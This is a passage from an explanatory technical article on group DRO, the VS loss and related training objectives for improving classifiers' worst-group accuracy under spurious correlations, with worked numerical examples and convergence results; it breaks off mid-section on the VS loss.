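# Group DRO, the VS loss and the tilted loss as ways to raise a classifier's accuracy on minority groups

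## Why training on average loss can fail small groups

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually train it to minimise its average error on a set of labelled examples. That average can be low even when the error rate on a small part of the data is high. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classifier that was right on 97.3% of test images overall but only 60.0% of the images in one rare group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the vector-scaling (VS) loss and the tilted loss change what training minimises in order to raise accuracy on such groups.

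The standard procedure, which all three modify, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each example a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, ERM looks for the model f that minimises

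(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average loss gives each of the n training examples the same weight, 1/n. A group that makes up 1% of the data therefore has 1% of the total weight in the loss the model learns to minimize.

### Groups and the datasets that contain them

A group is a subset of the data fixed in advance. In most of the research, each example has a label and an attribute, such as the background of a photograph, and each combination of the two forms one group. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. A minority group has few training examples compared with the others. It is often but not always the worst group, the one with the lowest test accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines minority group and worst group separately.

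Training on average loss is most likely to fail small groups when the attribute predicts the label. A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds for most training examples but not in every group. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study one under controlled conditions, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of them correctly.

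Two more datasets were prepared in the same format. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the crowdworkers who wrote its contradictions used words like "never" and "nobody" unusually often.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
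| CelebA | blond hair or not | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation (0.7%) |

Two other datasets that come up often are CivilComments and imbalanced CIFAR. The version of CivilComments in the *WILDS* benchmark collection (2020) has 450,000 online comments, 269,038 of them for training, which a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. Its 16 overlapping groups each combine a label with a mention of one of eight demographic identities. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), Cao, Wei and colleagues made imbalanced CIFAR by removing images from a collection of small photographs in 10 or 100 classes until some classes were rare. In a common setting, the largest class has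 100 times as many images as the smallest.

### Rare classes and rare groups

These datasets are unbalanced in different ways. In imbalanced CIFAR, whole classes are rare, and no attribute is involved. If the class proportions change at test time but each class looks the same as before, the change is called label shift. MultiNLI's three labels are equally common, but 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, so some groups within a class are rare. Waterbirds has both unequal classes and rare groups within them.

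Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input x as a set of core features, which identify the class, plus an attribute a:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] · [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence we want the model to use, the middle one measures how much the attribute favours the label, and the last is the frequency of the class. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images. Only 5% of them have a land background, against 74% of all images, so the middle factor is about 0.068. If we ignore the core features and multiply the other two factors, an image with a land background has a 1.6% chance of showing a waterbird. Balancing the two classes while keeping each class's mix of backgrounds would raise that chance only to 5%, so a remedy for rare classes can leave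 most of a spurious correlation in place.

### Measuring success

Average accuracy is a poor guide here, so researchers report other measures. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Balanced accuracy is the average of the class or group accuracies, with each counted equally. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model recognises members of the same class, for example the share of waterbirds over water that it identifies minus the share of waterbirds over land that it identifies. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the VS loss, uses a symmetric version for Waterbirds that averages the absolute gaps for waterbirds and landbirds.

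Raising the worst group's accuracy and closing the gap between groups are different aims. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of one group and 60% of another. A new version that scores 95% and 64% is four points better on the worse-off group, but the gap grows from 30 points to 31. A version that scores 58% on both has no gap, but it is less accurate on both groups than the original. The two measures can also rank real methods differently. On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues got a smaller gap with group DRO but slightly higher worst-group accuracy with their own loss, though that difference in accuracy was well within the spread between runs.

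Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the worst group is often small in the test set too. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men. At 85% accuracy, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two on that dataset is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### A hundred examples

A small invented dataset makes the problem concrete. It has 100 training examples. A majority group supplies 95 of them, and the current model has a loss of 0.2 on each; a minority group supplies the other 5, with a loss of 1.5 each. The average loss is

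(95 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.5) / 100 = 0.265

Under cross-entropy, a loss of 0.2 means the model gives the correct class a probability of 82%, and a loss of 1.5 means 22%. With only two classes, the model is therefore right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. Its average accuracy is 95%, its balanced accuracy over the two groups is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

A second model has a loss of 0.26 on each majority example and 0.5 on each minority example. It assigns the correct class a probability of 77% and 61% respectively, so it classifies all 100 examples correctly. But its average loss is 0.272, which is higher than the first model's, so the first model is better under ERM. Because the minority has 5% of the weight and the majority 95%, lowering every minority loss by 1.0 offsets a rise of at most 5/95, or about 0.053, in every majority loss, and here the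 rise is 0.06.

Some models can do well on both the majority and the minority group, but training may still fail to find them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a two-layer neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes many small corrections to the network. In their data, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, while a third input matches the label everywhere except in the minority group. A predictor that uses only the third input is right on all of the majority and none of the minority. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The majority examples soon lie far on the correct side of the decision boundary, so their losses become small, and so do the corrections that would teach the network the true rule. The proof requires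 the minority share to fall towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, preliminary evidence suggests that the network can eventually learn the true rule, though it also keeps the shortcut.

### Models that fit everything

Many modern neural networks, however, are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough capacity to fit every training example. Such a model can push all 100 losses in the invented dataset close to zero, so lowering one group's loss no longer means raising another's, at least on the training data. Engineers often keep training after the training error has reached zero, a stage known as the terminal phase of training.

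The Waterbirds model that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had classified all of its training images correctly, so its errors appeared only on the test data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also describes models that often fit the minority groups perfectly in training but do poorly on them at test time.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers the explanation that, among the models that fit the training data, training tends to find one that has to memorise few examples. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background leaves 240 exceptions out of 4,795 training images. If birds are harder to tell apart than backgrounds, a rule that uses the bird may leave more exceptions. The network can then use the background and memorise the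 240, but memorising them doesn't help it classify a new photograph of a gull in a forest.

Regularisation is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Common forms are a penalty on large parameters and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. Because some training error then remains, lowering it for one group can again raise it for another, and the training objective determines how the error is divided between them.

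Training on average loss (ERM) doesn't necessarily fail small groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies widely with tuning, from 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) to 85.5% in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.

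### Two older remedies

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight. The method comes from statistics, where it is used to estimate an average over one population from a sample of another. Each observation gets a weight of q(x)/p(x), its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sampled one (Byrd and Lipton, 2018, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*). For groups, the usual weight is one over the group's frequency. In the invented dataset, that is 1/0.05 = 20 for a minority example and 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for a majority example, which gives each group half of the total weight. The second model then has a lower weighted average loss than the first, 0.38 compared with 0.85. Drawing minority examples more often during training has the same effect in expectation.

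This weighting works in theory because the losses are well above zero. In an overparameterised network, the losses can fall close to zero, and multiplying them by twenty then makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights had a clear effect early in training, but that the effect faded as unregularised networks continued to train.

Undersampling discards majority examples at random until all groups are the same size. The invented dataset would shrink to 10 examples, 5 from each group. Waterbirds would shrink from 4,795 images to 224, with 56 in each of its four groups. Losing this much data is a serious drawback, and Cao and colleagues consider the method infeasible when the imbalance is extreme. However, undersampling removes the spurious correlation itself. In the 224 remaining images, the background predicts the label correctly only half the time. A network that relied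 on it would have to memorise 112 exceptions, so the shortcut would no longer avoid much memorisation.

Both remedies set how much each group counts before training begins. Group DRO instead minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. The VS loss multiplies and shifts the model's scores by amounts that depend on the class or group, and the tilted loss gives more weight to examples that currently have a high loss.

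## Group DRO: minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Sagawa and colleagues derived the group DRO objective from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a broader method that prepares a model for a set of possible test distributions.

### From a set of mixtures to a single group

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let 𝒬 be the set of distributions that the model might meet. DRO minimises the expected loss under the worst member of that set:

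min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

In group DRO, 𝒬 contains every mixture of the m groups. A mixture takes a share q_g of its examples from each group g. The shares are at least zero and add up to one, and each group looks the same inside as it did in training. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, the loss on the mixture is

q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ)

This is a weighted average of m numbers, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. It equals the largest when the worst group's share is 1 and all the others are 0. The worst mixture therefore always consists of a single group (if several groups tie, any one of them will do), and the objective becomes

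min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

In the invented dataset of 100 examples, the model that fails the minority has a loss of 0.2 on the majority and 1.5 on the minority. On a mixture with a minority share of q, its loss is 0.2 + 1.3q, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at q = 1. The alternative model has losses of 0.26 and 0.5, so its maximum is 0.5. Average loss slightly favours the model that fails the minority, while group DRO favours the alternative, whose maximum loss is lower regardless of the sizes of the groups.

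A low maximum loss also gives some protection if the proportions of the groups change. If no group has an average loss above 0.5, no mixture of those groups does either. But this applies to each group's expected loss, and training can only use the average over the group's training examples. For a small group the two can differ widely, which is one reason group DRO needs regularisation. The method also needs a group label for every training example, though not for the examples it classifies later.

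### Earlier versions with a milder worst case

Two earlier papers had already grouped the data and limited how bad the worst case could be. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) began with a form of DRO that can reweight every example separately, up to a limit on the total change. They proved that this achieves little in classification. A classifier gets each example either right or wrong, so the worst reweighting moves weight from the right ones to the wrong ones. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate, and the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate.

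Their solution was to give all examples in a category the same weight, so that only the proportions of the categories could change. A category might be a class, a subtype of a class, or the place where someone collected the data. For one common measure of the change, and a small enough limit δ, the worst-case loss is

average loss + √δ × standard deviation of the category losses

where larger categories count for more in the standard deviation. With δ = 0.5, the invented dataset gives 0.465 for the model that fails the minority and 0.309 for the alternative. The order is the same as under group DRO, but the majority keeps most of its weight.

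Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as categories. On seven of them, their method produced a lower worst-case error than training on average loss. On Adult, which uses US census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Reweighting each example separately left the worst-case error at 30.4%.

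*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) uses topics as groups. A language model trained on 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news had a perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, of 43 on reviews, compared with 32 for a model trained on reviews alone. The paper's method sorts sentences into topics automatically and minimises the loss on the worst mixture of topics, but no topic's share may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. The mixture is fixed when α = 1, and any topic can fill it, as in group DRO, once α is as small as the smallest topic's share. The method lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

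Oren and colleagues also found that using raw losses puts too much weight on topics that are hard for any model, so they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss on each topic. Group DRO has no such correction, which can matter. Suppose the labels of one group in a two-class problem are random, with both classes equally likely. No model can get its expected loss on that group below ln 2, about 0.693. The losses of all the other groups can then rise to 0.693 without raising the maximum, so under this objective a model that gives each class a 50% probability on every input is as good as one that classifies the other groups perfectly.

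Capping the group weights can limit the damage. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) describes a version in which no group's weight can exceed 1/(pm), where m is the number of groups. The objective is then the average loss over the fraction p of groups with the highest losses. With ten groups and p = 0.2, a single group whose loss stays high however the model is trained gets at most half of the weight.

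### The training algorithm

Computing every group's loss over the full dataset before each small change to the model would be very slow. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues needs only one example at a time. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, starting at 1/m, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group g, with the same probability for every group, and then a training example from that group.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ).
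3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the parameters from θ to θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_q and η_θ are step sizes that the engineer chooses. The second step raises the weights of groups with high losses, and the last step makes larger corrections for groups with high weights. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples.

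In the invented dataset, each group starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose that η_q is 0.1 and that every step uses the losses of both groups. The minority's weight is multiplied by exp(0.15) = 1.162 and the majority's by exp(0.02) = 1.020. After division by their sum, the minority has 0.53. If the losses stayed at 1.5 and 0.2, its weight after t steps would be

q_minority = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.13t))

which is about 0.99 after 35 steps. Drawing one group at a time would take about twice as many steps on average.

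In real training the losses change. As the minority's weight grows, the model improves on the minority, and the weight then grows more slowly. When the minority's loss is 1.5 and the majority's is 0.2, each step multiplies the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's by 1.14. At losses of 0.5 and 0.26, each step multiplies it by only 1.02. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal, and they shift back towards the majority if its loss becomes higher. The ratio at any moment is exp(η_q × the sum of all past differences in loss), so it measures how much harder one group has been than the other over the whole of training.

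The algorithm of Oren and colleagues ranks the topics by their average past loss and gives the highest permitted weight to those with the highest loss, so the weights change in jumps. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. They update the weights gradually instead, which takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training, and they prove that their algorithm converges.

### How quickly the algorithm converges

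The proof covers losses that are convex in the parameters. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global minimum. Cross-entropy is convex for a linear classifier but not for a neural network.

Let ε_T be the highest group loss of the parameters averaged over T steps, minus the lowest value that any parameters could achieve. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its expected value is at most

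2m · √( 10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² ln m) / T )

The three constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Because T is under the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of groups, m, is outside the square root, so doubling m takes slightly more than four times as many steps to reach the same bound.

Soma and colleagues improved the dependence on m by changing how the algorithm draws its examples. Their version draws each group with a probability equal to its current weight, so it spends more of its steps on the groups that are doing badly. It then makes an ordinary correction to the model and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ/q_g). Dividing by q_g makes up for the fact that groups with low weights rarely come up. The error is now of the order of

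√( (G²D² + M² m ln m) / T )

where G, D and M limit the gradient, the range of the parameters and the loss. A second version, with a different rule for the weights, removes the factor ln m. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy then grows with m at most, where the original bound grew with m² or slightly faster.

No algorithm can beat the second version by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Soma and colleagues built a problem with m − 1 identical groups, except that one may have a loss higher by δ. If an algorithm draws T examples, at least one of these groups supplies at most T/(m − 1) of them. Detecting a difference of δ in noisy losses takes about 1/δ² examples, so any algorithm can miss a difference of about √(m/T).

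Both versions also converged faster in practice. Soma and colleagues trained linear models on Adult, with six groups defined by race and sex, and on artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups. The advantage over the original algorithm grew with the number of groups. For Waterbirds, with four groups, the improvement in the bound is only about a factor of two. The experiments measured how quickly the training objective fell, not whether the models were more accurate on new data.

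### When fixed weights could do the same job

Ordinary importance weighting might give the same model as group DRO if the right weights were known in advance. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the group DRO solution is among the minimisers of the average loss for some fixed mixture of the groups, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the sets of parameters and mixtures are convex, closed and bounded. The proof uses the fact that, under these conditions, minimising over models and maximising over mixtures gives the same loss in either order.

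The fixed weights that minimise the worst group's loss depend on the shapes of the groups' loss curves. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and two groups have losses of θ² and 4(1 − θ)². The larger loss is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both are 0.44. Weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second give the same θ. Equal weights give θ = 0.8 and losses of 0.64 and 0.16, so the worst loss is 44% higher. The usual choice of weight, one over the group's frequency, ignores the shapes of the curves. Finding the right weights is as hard as solving group DRO itself.

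Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common data points and one parameter. The group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to one of two other solutions, both with a worst loss of 1.0.

Suppose one extreme solution has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, the other extreme has 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. With equal weights, each extreme has an average loss of 0.5 and the compromise has 0.6. With unequal weights, the extreme with zero loss on the heavier point has an average below 0.5. The compromise therefore never has the lowest average, even though its worst loss is 0.6 rather than 1. This could not happen with a convex loss, because the solution halfway between the two extremes would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, so a compromise at 0.6 would not be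 the best available.

The counterexample proves that the two methods can differ for neural networks, but it doesn't establish how often or by how much. Like importance weighting, group DRO stops making a difference once a network reaches zero loss on every training example, because the worst-off group's loss is then zero too.

### Allowing for the size of each group

Even with regularisation, a model usually fits a small group's training examples better than it classifies new ones. In one strongly regularised Waterbirds model, training accuracy was 15.4 points higher than test accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point higher for the largest. If the groups' training losses are equal, the model will therefore still do worse on new photographs from the smallest group.

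Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that estimates how much each group's loss will rise between training and testing:

min over θ of [ max over g of ( L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ) ]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant the engineer chooses. With C = 2, the term is 2/√56 = 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. To make the two adjusted losses equal, training has to bring the loss on waterbirds on land about 0.23 below the loss on landbirds on land. The same term would have no effect in training on average loss, because it would only add a constant that doesn't depend on θ.

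The square root comes from the general form of theoretical bounds on overfitting, but the term is a rule of thumb. Using it means assuming that two groups of the same size overfit equally, even if one is far more varied. Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 for C and chose between them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For Waterbirds they chose C = 2. At C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and small groups did better at the expense of large ones. Choosing C this way therefore requires enough validation examples from the small groups to tell these settings apart.

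### Guarantees without convexity

The convergence results so far don't apply to neural networks, for which most engineers would want group DRO. General theory for non-convex problems gives weaker guarantees. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss noticeably and no small change to the weights raises it noticeably. Such a point may still be a poor solution. For a smooth loss that is linear in the weights, as in group DRO, their bound on the number of gradient computations grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted size of the remaining slope. Halving ε can therefore take 16 times as much computation.

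*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a much smaller model, a single artificial neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of d inputs and applies a fixed function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Its squared loss is not convex. The guarantee allows errors of any kind in the labels, but it requires that the inputs not have heavy tails and that in every group they vary enough in all directions.

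Under these conditions, the algorithm returns a neuron close to the best one. When the groups are weighted in the way that is worst for the best neuron, the returned neuron's loss is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error ε. The number of examples needed grows with md/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known rate for convex losses. Some constant above 1 is unavoidable for any reasonably fast algorithm, even with a single group. The constant in the proof is over 19,000 when the parameter that describes the inputs' tails is 1, and Cao and colleagues did not try to reduce it. The theorem shows that fast training with this kind of guarantee is possible for one non-convex model, but it does not usefully predict the loss.

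Unlike earlier algorithms, this one extends the group weights' latest change a little further before it updates the model, so the model responds to where the weights are heading. This step takes little compute because there are far fewer groups than parameters. Cao and colleagues tried the idea on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using different sources of training text as groups. After 92.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87%, compared with 48.91% for an existing way of reweighting the sources. BoolQ alone accounts for about two thirds of the difference, and the other ten tasks improved by 0.3 points on average. The test also measured average accuracy, whereas group DRO is meant to reduce the loss of the worst-off group.

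### Learning how far the weights may move

Group DRO allows all the weight to go to one group, while group-balanced training keeps the weights equal. A penalty on unequal weights gives everything in between. In place of the plain maximum, training then uses

max over q of [ Σ q_g L_g(θ) − (ρ/2) Σ (q_g − 1/m)² ]

If ρ is zero, this is group DRO, and if ρ is very large, the weights stay close to 1/m. In the invented dataset, when the minority's loss is 1.5 and the majority's is 0.2, the minority's weight is 1 for any ρ up to 1.3, 0.75 at ρ = 2.6 and 0.55 at ρ = 13.

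Engineers normally choose ρ by training a separate model for each candidate value and comparing the results on validation data. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to learn ρ during training instead. Bilevel optimisation places one minimisation problem inside another. Here, the inner problem fits the network's final linear layer to the training data, with ρ and the features held fixed. The outer problem adjusts ρ and the features to minimise the highest group loss on the validation data. The inner problem is convex in the layer's parameters because the layer is linear, and the outer problem can use any value of ρ rather than a short list.

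The same arrangement can learn other settings. In one version, Shen and colleagues shift each example's features slightly in the most harmful direction, to prepare the model for changes within a group, and the outer problem learns the size of the shift for each group. Another version handles data with few group labels. A second model estimates the probability that each unlabelled example belongs to each group, and the outer problem trains this model to improve the classifier's worst-group loss on the validation data, even if the estimates become less accurate.

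Shen and colleagues report that their method improves predictions for the worst-off group when the test data differ from the training data both between and within groups. Unlike ordinary tuning, it uses the validation data to train the network's features as well as to set ρ, so a low loss on those data is no longer independent evidence that the model works. An engineer would need more examples with group labels to check the model, including some from the smallest groups.

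## The VS loss: moving the decision boundary away from the minority

Many models can reach zero loss on every training example, and some of them classify new minority examples much better than others. Group DRO has no effect once all the losses are zero, but the vector-scaling (VS) loss of Kini and colleagues influences which of these models training moves toward. It changes the scores inside the loss so that a minority example needs a higher score than a majority example to reach the same low loss.

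### Three parameters for each class

With two classes, a model can give each input x a single score f(x). Let the minority class have the label y = +1 and the majority y = −1. The model predicts the class whose sign matches the score, so y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. Ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and the VS loss adds three parameters that depend on the example's class:

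ℓ = ω_y · log(1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y · y f(x)))

The weight ω_y multiplies the whole loss, as in importance weighting. The shift ι_y is a constant added inside the exponent, and the multiplier Δ_y scales the score. All three apply only in training. The model classifies new inputs using f(x) alone.

Suppose the 95 majority and 5 minority examples of the invented dataset are two classes. One rule for the multiplier is Δ_y = (N_y/N_max)^γ, where N_y is the size of the class and N_max is the size of the largest class. With γ = 0.3, Δ is 1 for the majority and (5/95)^0.3 ≈ 0.41 for the minority. If ω = 1 and ι = 0, a majority example with a score of 3 on the correct side has a loss of 0.05. A minority example with the same score has a loss of 0.25, and its loss falls to 0.05 only when its score reaches about 7.3.

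With more than two classes, the model gives each class c its own score f_c(x), and the loss is

ℓ = −ω_y · log[ exp(Δ_y f_y(x) + ι_y) / Σ_c exp(Δ_c f_c(x) + ι_c) ]

The VS loss is named after vector scaling, an older method that multiplies and shifts a trained model's scores to make its probabilities more accurate.

### Earlier losses as special cases

Fixing some of the parameters gives four simpler losses:

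| Loss | Weight ω | Shift ι | Multiplier Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | one over the class's frequency | 0 | 1 |
| Logit-adjusted (LA) loss | 1 | depends on the class | 1 |
| Class-dependent temperature (CDT) loss | 1 | 0 | depends on the class |

The margin loss that Cao and colleagues tested on imbalanced CIFAR is a version of the LA loss, with shifts based on the fourth root of the class sizes. Menon and colleagues later proposed a shift of log π_y in the multiclass formula, where π_y is the frequency of class y. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training makes exp(f_y + log π_y) proportional to P(y | x), the probability of the class given the input. Then exp(f_y) is proportional to P(y | x)/π_y, so class frequency no longer affects the score.

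For example, an input might have a 20% chance of belonging to a minority class that makes up 5% of the data. Ordinary cross-entropy favours the majority, 80% to 20%. Dividing each probability by the class's frequency gives 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the minority and 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 for the majority, so the model predicts the minority. Choosing the class with the higher ratio gives the lowest possible balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy). *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) credits Menon and colleagues with the proof. But the result applies in the limit of unlimited data, whereas an overparameterised model has few enough training examples to fit them all.

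### The sign of the shift

The shift ι_y has opposite signs in the two formulas. In the binary formula, a larger ι_y raises the loss on examples of class y, so the minority should have the larger value. Setting ι_y = log(1/π_y) gives 3.0 for the minority and 0.05 for the majority in the invented dataset. The multiclass formula adds ι_y to the score of class y, so the minority should have the smaller value, and ι_y = log π_y gives −3.0 and −0.05. This lowers the minority's score inside the loss, so training has to raise f_y to compensate.

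Kini and colleagues use both conventions. For Waterbirds they set the shift to −(N/N_max)^(−0.3), where N is the group's size. This gives −3.5 for the 56 waterbirds on land and −1 for the largest group. These values fit the multiclass convention, although the paper presents them alongside the binary group formula. Using them unchanged in the binary formula would weaken the minority's influence early in training.

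### Parameters for groups

For spurious correlations, each combination of label y and attribute g has its own parameters:

ℓ = ω_{y,g} · log(1 + exp(ι_{y,g} − Δ_{y,g} · y f(x)))

With γ = 0.3, the multipliers for Waterbirds are 0.29 for waterbirds on land, 0.41 for landbirds on water, 0.70 for waterbirds on water and 1 for landbirds on land. Like group DRO, this version needs group labels for the training examples.

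Kini and colleagues also combined the two methods by running the group DRO algorithm with the VS loss in place of cross-entropy. Because the minority's multiplier is smaller, making the groups' VS losses equal requires higher scores for the minority than for the majority. On Waterbirds, the combination had higher worst-group accuracy than either method alone. The theorems below cover only the VS loss on its own.

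### Why only the multiplier matters in the long run

The main theorem is about linear classifiers, whose score f(x) = ⟨w, h(x)⟩ is a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such a w doubles every score and lowers the loss on every training example. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w, and the weights keep growing as training continues. The decision boundary depends only on the direction of w.

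Kini and colleagues proved that this direction approaches that of a cost-sensitive support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM chooses the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The cost-sensitive version finds the shortest w that satisfies

- f(x) ≥ δ for every minority example, and
- f(x) ≤ −1 for every majority example.

The VS loss sets the margin ratio δ to Δ₋/Δ₊, the majority's multiplier divided by the minority's. In the invented dataset, δ is 1/0.41 ≈ 2.4. Suppose the examples lie along a line, with a gap of 10 units between the classes. An ordinary SVM puts the boundary 5 units from each class. With a margin ratio of 2.4, the boundary is 7.1 units from the minority and 2.9 from the majority.

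To see why ω and ι drop out, write w as a length R times a direction u, and let mᵢ be the distance of example i from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. When the scores are high, the loss of example i is approximately

exp(log ωᵢ + ιᵢ − R Δᵢ mᵢ)

A weight of 20 adds log 20 ≈ 3.0 to the exponent, just as a shift of 3.0 does. Both stay fixed during training, but the exponent's last term grows in proportion to R, so eventually the example with the smallest Δᵢmᵢ accounts for nearly all of the loss.

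Let M be the largest value of the smallest Δᵢmᵢ that any direction can achieve. The cost-sensitive SVM's direction achieves M, so its total loss is at most a constant times exp(−RM). In a clearly different direction, at least one example has a Δᵢmᵢ of no more than (1 − ε)M for some positive ε, and that example's loss alone is at least another constant times exp(−R(1 − ε)M). The ratio of this loss to the SVM direction's total loss grows at least as fast as exp(εRM), so for a large enough R it exceeds any fixed factor from ω and ι.

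Training may take a long time to approach the limit. In a version of the theorem for training with very small gradient steps, the length of w grows with the logarithm of the training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles it, so ω and ι can still matter in a run of ordinary length. A penalty on large weights stops the growth. In simulations by Kini and colleagues, a classifier trained with a small penalty performed much like one whose training was stopped early, when w had the same length, and the LA loss could then do better than the CDT loss.

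The multiplier's benefit also depends on the data being separable. In a simulation with 100 training examples, the CDT loss had a lower balanced error than the LA loss once the model had about 45 features, enough to separate the classes. With fewer features, the LA loss did better.

### Moving a boundary and turning it

For two classes, the cost-sensitive SVM differs very little from the ordinary one. Kini and colleagues proved that if the classifier has a free intercept (a constant added to every score), changing δ does not change the direction of the boundary. Training an ordinary SVM and adding (δ − 1)/(δ + 1) to its scores gives the same predictions.

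The LA loss amounts to a similar correction. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) treats gradient descent with logit adjustment as equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training followed by a change to the intercepts. This fits the theorem, because a correction of fixed size has less effect as the scores grow, while the multiplier's correction grows with them.

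Unlike a minority class, a minority group can have members on both sides of the boundary. Moving the boundary away from waterbirds on land brings it closer to landbirds on water. The group-sensitive SVM, to which the group VS loss converges, requires minority-group examples to score at least δ on the correct side and majority-group examples to score at least 1. To meet both requirements, it may have to rotate the boundary and so rely on different features. Kini and colleagues warn that δ is then harder to interpret as a ratio of margins.

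### The wrong direction at the start

Early in training, the multiplier can work against the minority. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to

ω_y Δ_y σ(ι_y − Δ_y · y f(x))

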